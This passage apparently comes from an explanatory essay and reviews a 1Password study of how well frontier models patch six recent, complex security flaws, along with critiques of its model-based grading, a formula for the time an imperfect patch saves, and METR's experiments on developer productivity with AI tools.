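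### Six difficult security flaws

Follow-up fixes are a poor guide to security, because a flaw can remain in a program for years before anyone reports it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, from a research group at the password and security software company 1Password, tested security patches directly in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They chose six serious flaws that became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have seen the fixes in training. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Java framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Each official fix changed several files, functions or routes through the code.

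The researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches in three ways: in one go, by revising with the help of a validator, and by exploring the project freely. They used nine prompts per flaw, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the fix, and ran each combination of model, method and prompt 20 times. This produced 6,480 patches, of which they excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

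1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

These rates show that the information in the prompt mattered, but not whether a validator in the loop helped, because they pool the three ways of working. With only vetted, correct guidance, the share of clean fixes was 31%. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The first two rates probably include patches that closed the flaw but changed other behaviour. The models often followed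 wrong guidance even when the results of running the program contradicted it.

Other studies have found the same kinds of failure. Many patches blocked the route used by the proof of concept but left a similar route open. Others replaced a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones, or rejected valid input along with malicious input. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, user input could reach a component that evaluates text as code. The models often added escape characters to make the input harmless but left the dangerous component in place. A sound fix replaces that component with a restricted version.

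Six flaws are too few to estimate how often agents repair security flaws in general, however many patches the models write for each. Results varied widely between the six, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones. The average success rate on PatchBench's much larger set was about 45%.

The grading is a larger problem. The two models scored their own patches and each other's, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points to the paper's statement that these grades agreed with human review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux patches, the graders missed most cases of one error. The maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, like the one in the shopping-basket example, and they corrected it one commit later. The graders used the first fix as the correct answer. Of the 783 Linux patches, 248 repeated the error, and the graders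 caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the reported share of patches that add a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%.

Other criticisms suggest that the study was too hard on the models. Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. It found that some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to run tests, and that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Wheeler notes that blocking one exploit isn't a full repair, so the gap between 86% and 26% partly reflects the usual difference between plausible and correct patches.

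The reviewers had interests too. Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, points out in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that the firm was OpenAI's partner in a patching programme that the FLAWED paper criticises, and the authors' previous employer. Hussain also criticises the paper for overlooking obvious earlier work, such as AutoPatchBench, and for describing comments from three industry colleagues as peer review. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce. The 26% is best read as a rough success rate for hard flaws under a mixture of good and bad instructions, and errors could have made it too high or too low.

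The paper has no human baseline, and people also get such fixes wrong. Besides the Linux error, flyingpenguin's post mentions one in the web server freenginx. Its maintainers rejected a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own, which let a client crash the server. These two cases came to light because something had gone wrong, so they can't establish a human error rate. But they are a reason not to assume human patches are perfect when judging agents.

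### Time saved by an imperfect patch

A patch that needs an edit can still save time, and so can an agent whose patches often fail. Let *w* be the time a developer needs to write the fix alone and *r* the time needed to review an agent's patch. A share *m* of the patches is ready to merge, a share *e* needs an edit that takes time *d*, and the rest are useless, so the developer starts again. The agent saves time on average if

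$$r < m\,w + e\,(w - d)$$

For example, suppose a fix would take a developer 60 minutes. If 35% of the agent's patches are ready and another 35% need 20 minutes of editing, the agent saves time on average as long as a review takes less than 35 minutes. If the developer threw away every patch that wasn't ready, a review would have to take less than 21 minutes.

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviews of complex security patches take far longer than that, because judging whether such a patch is fully correct takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If *r* is as large as *w*, the agent can't save time even if every patch is ready to merge. Each attempt, including its automatic validation, costs only $2.11 to $2.81. At a success rate of 26%, that is roughly $8 to $11 per clean fix, but someone still has to pick it out from the others. The argument is weaker for a small bug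 in code that the reviewer knows well, where a glance may be enough. But the formula leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses, which can take time to fix later.

The best experiments on time saved concern AI tools in general, not patches that an agent submits for review. METR (2026) describes its earlier experiment, with data from February to June 2025, in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. The developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. A second experiment began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understates the gain. METR thinks that developers saved more time in early 2026 than a year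 earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the second set of data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an overall speedup of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which suggests they had some ability to tell where the tools would help.

People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's staff estimated the least added value of any group, perhaps because they knew people tend to overestimate their gains.
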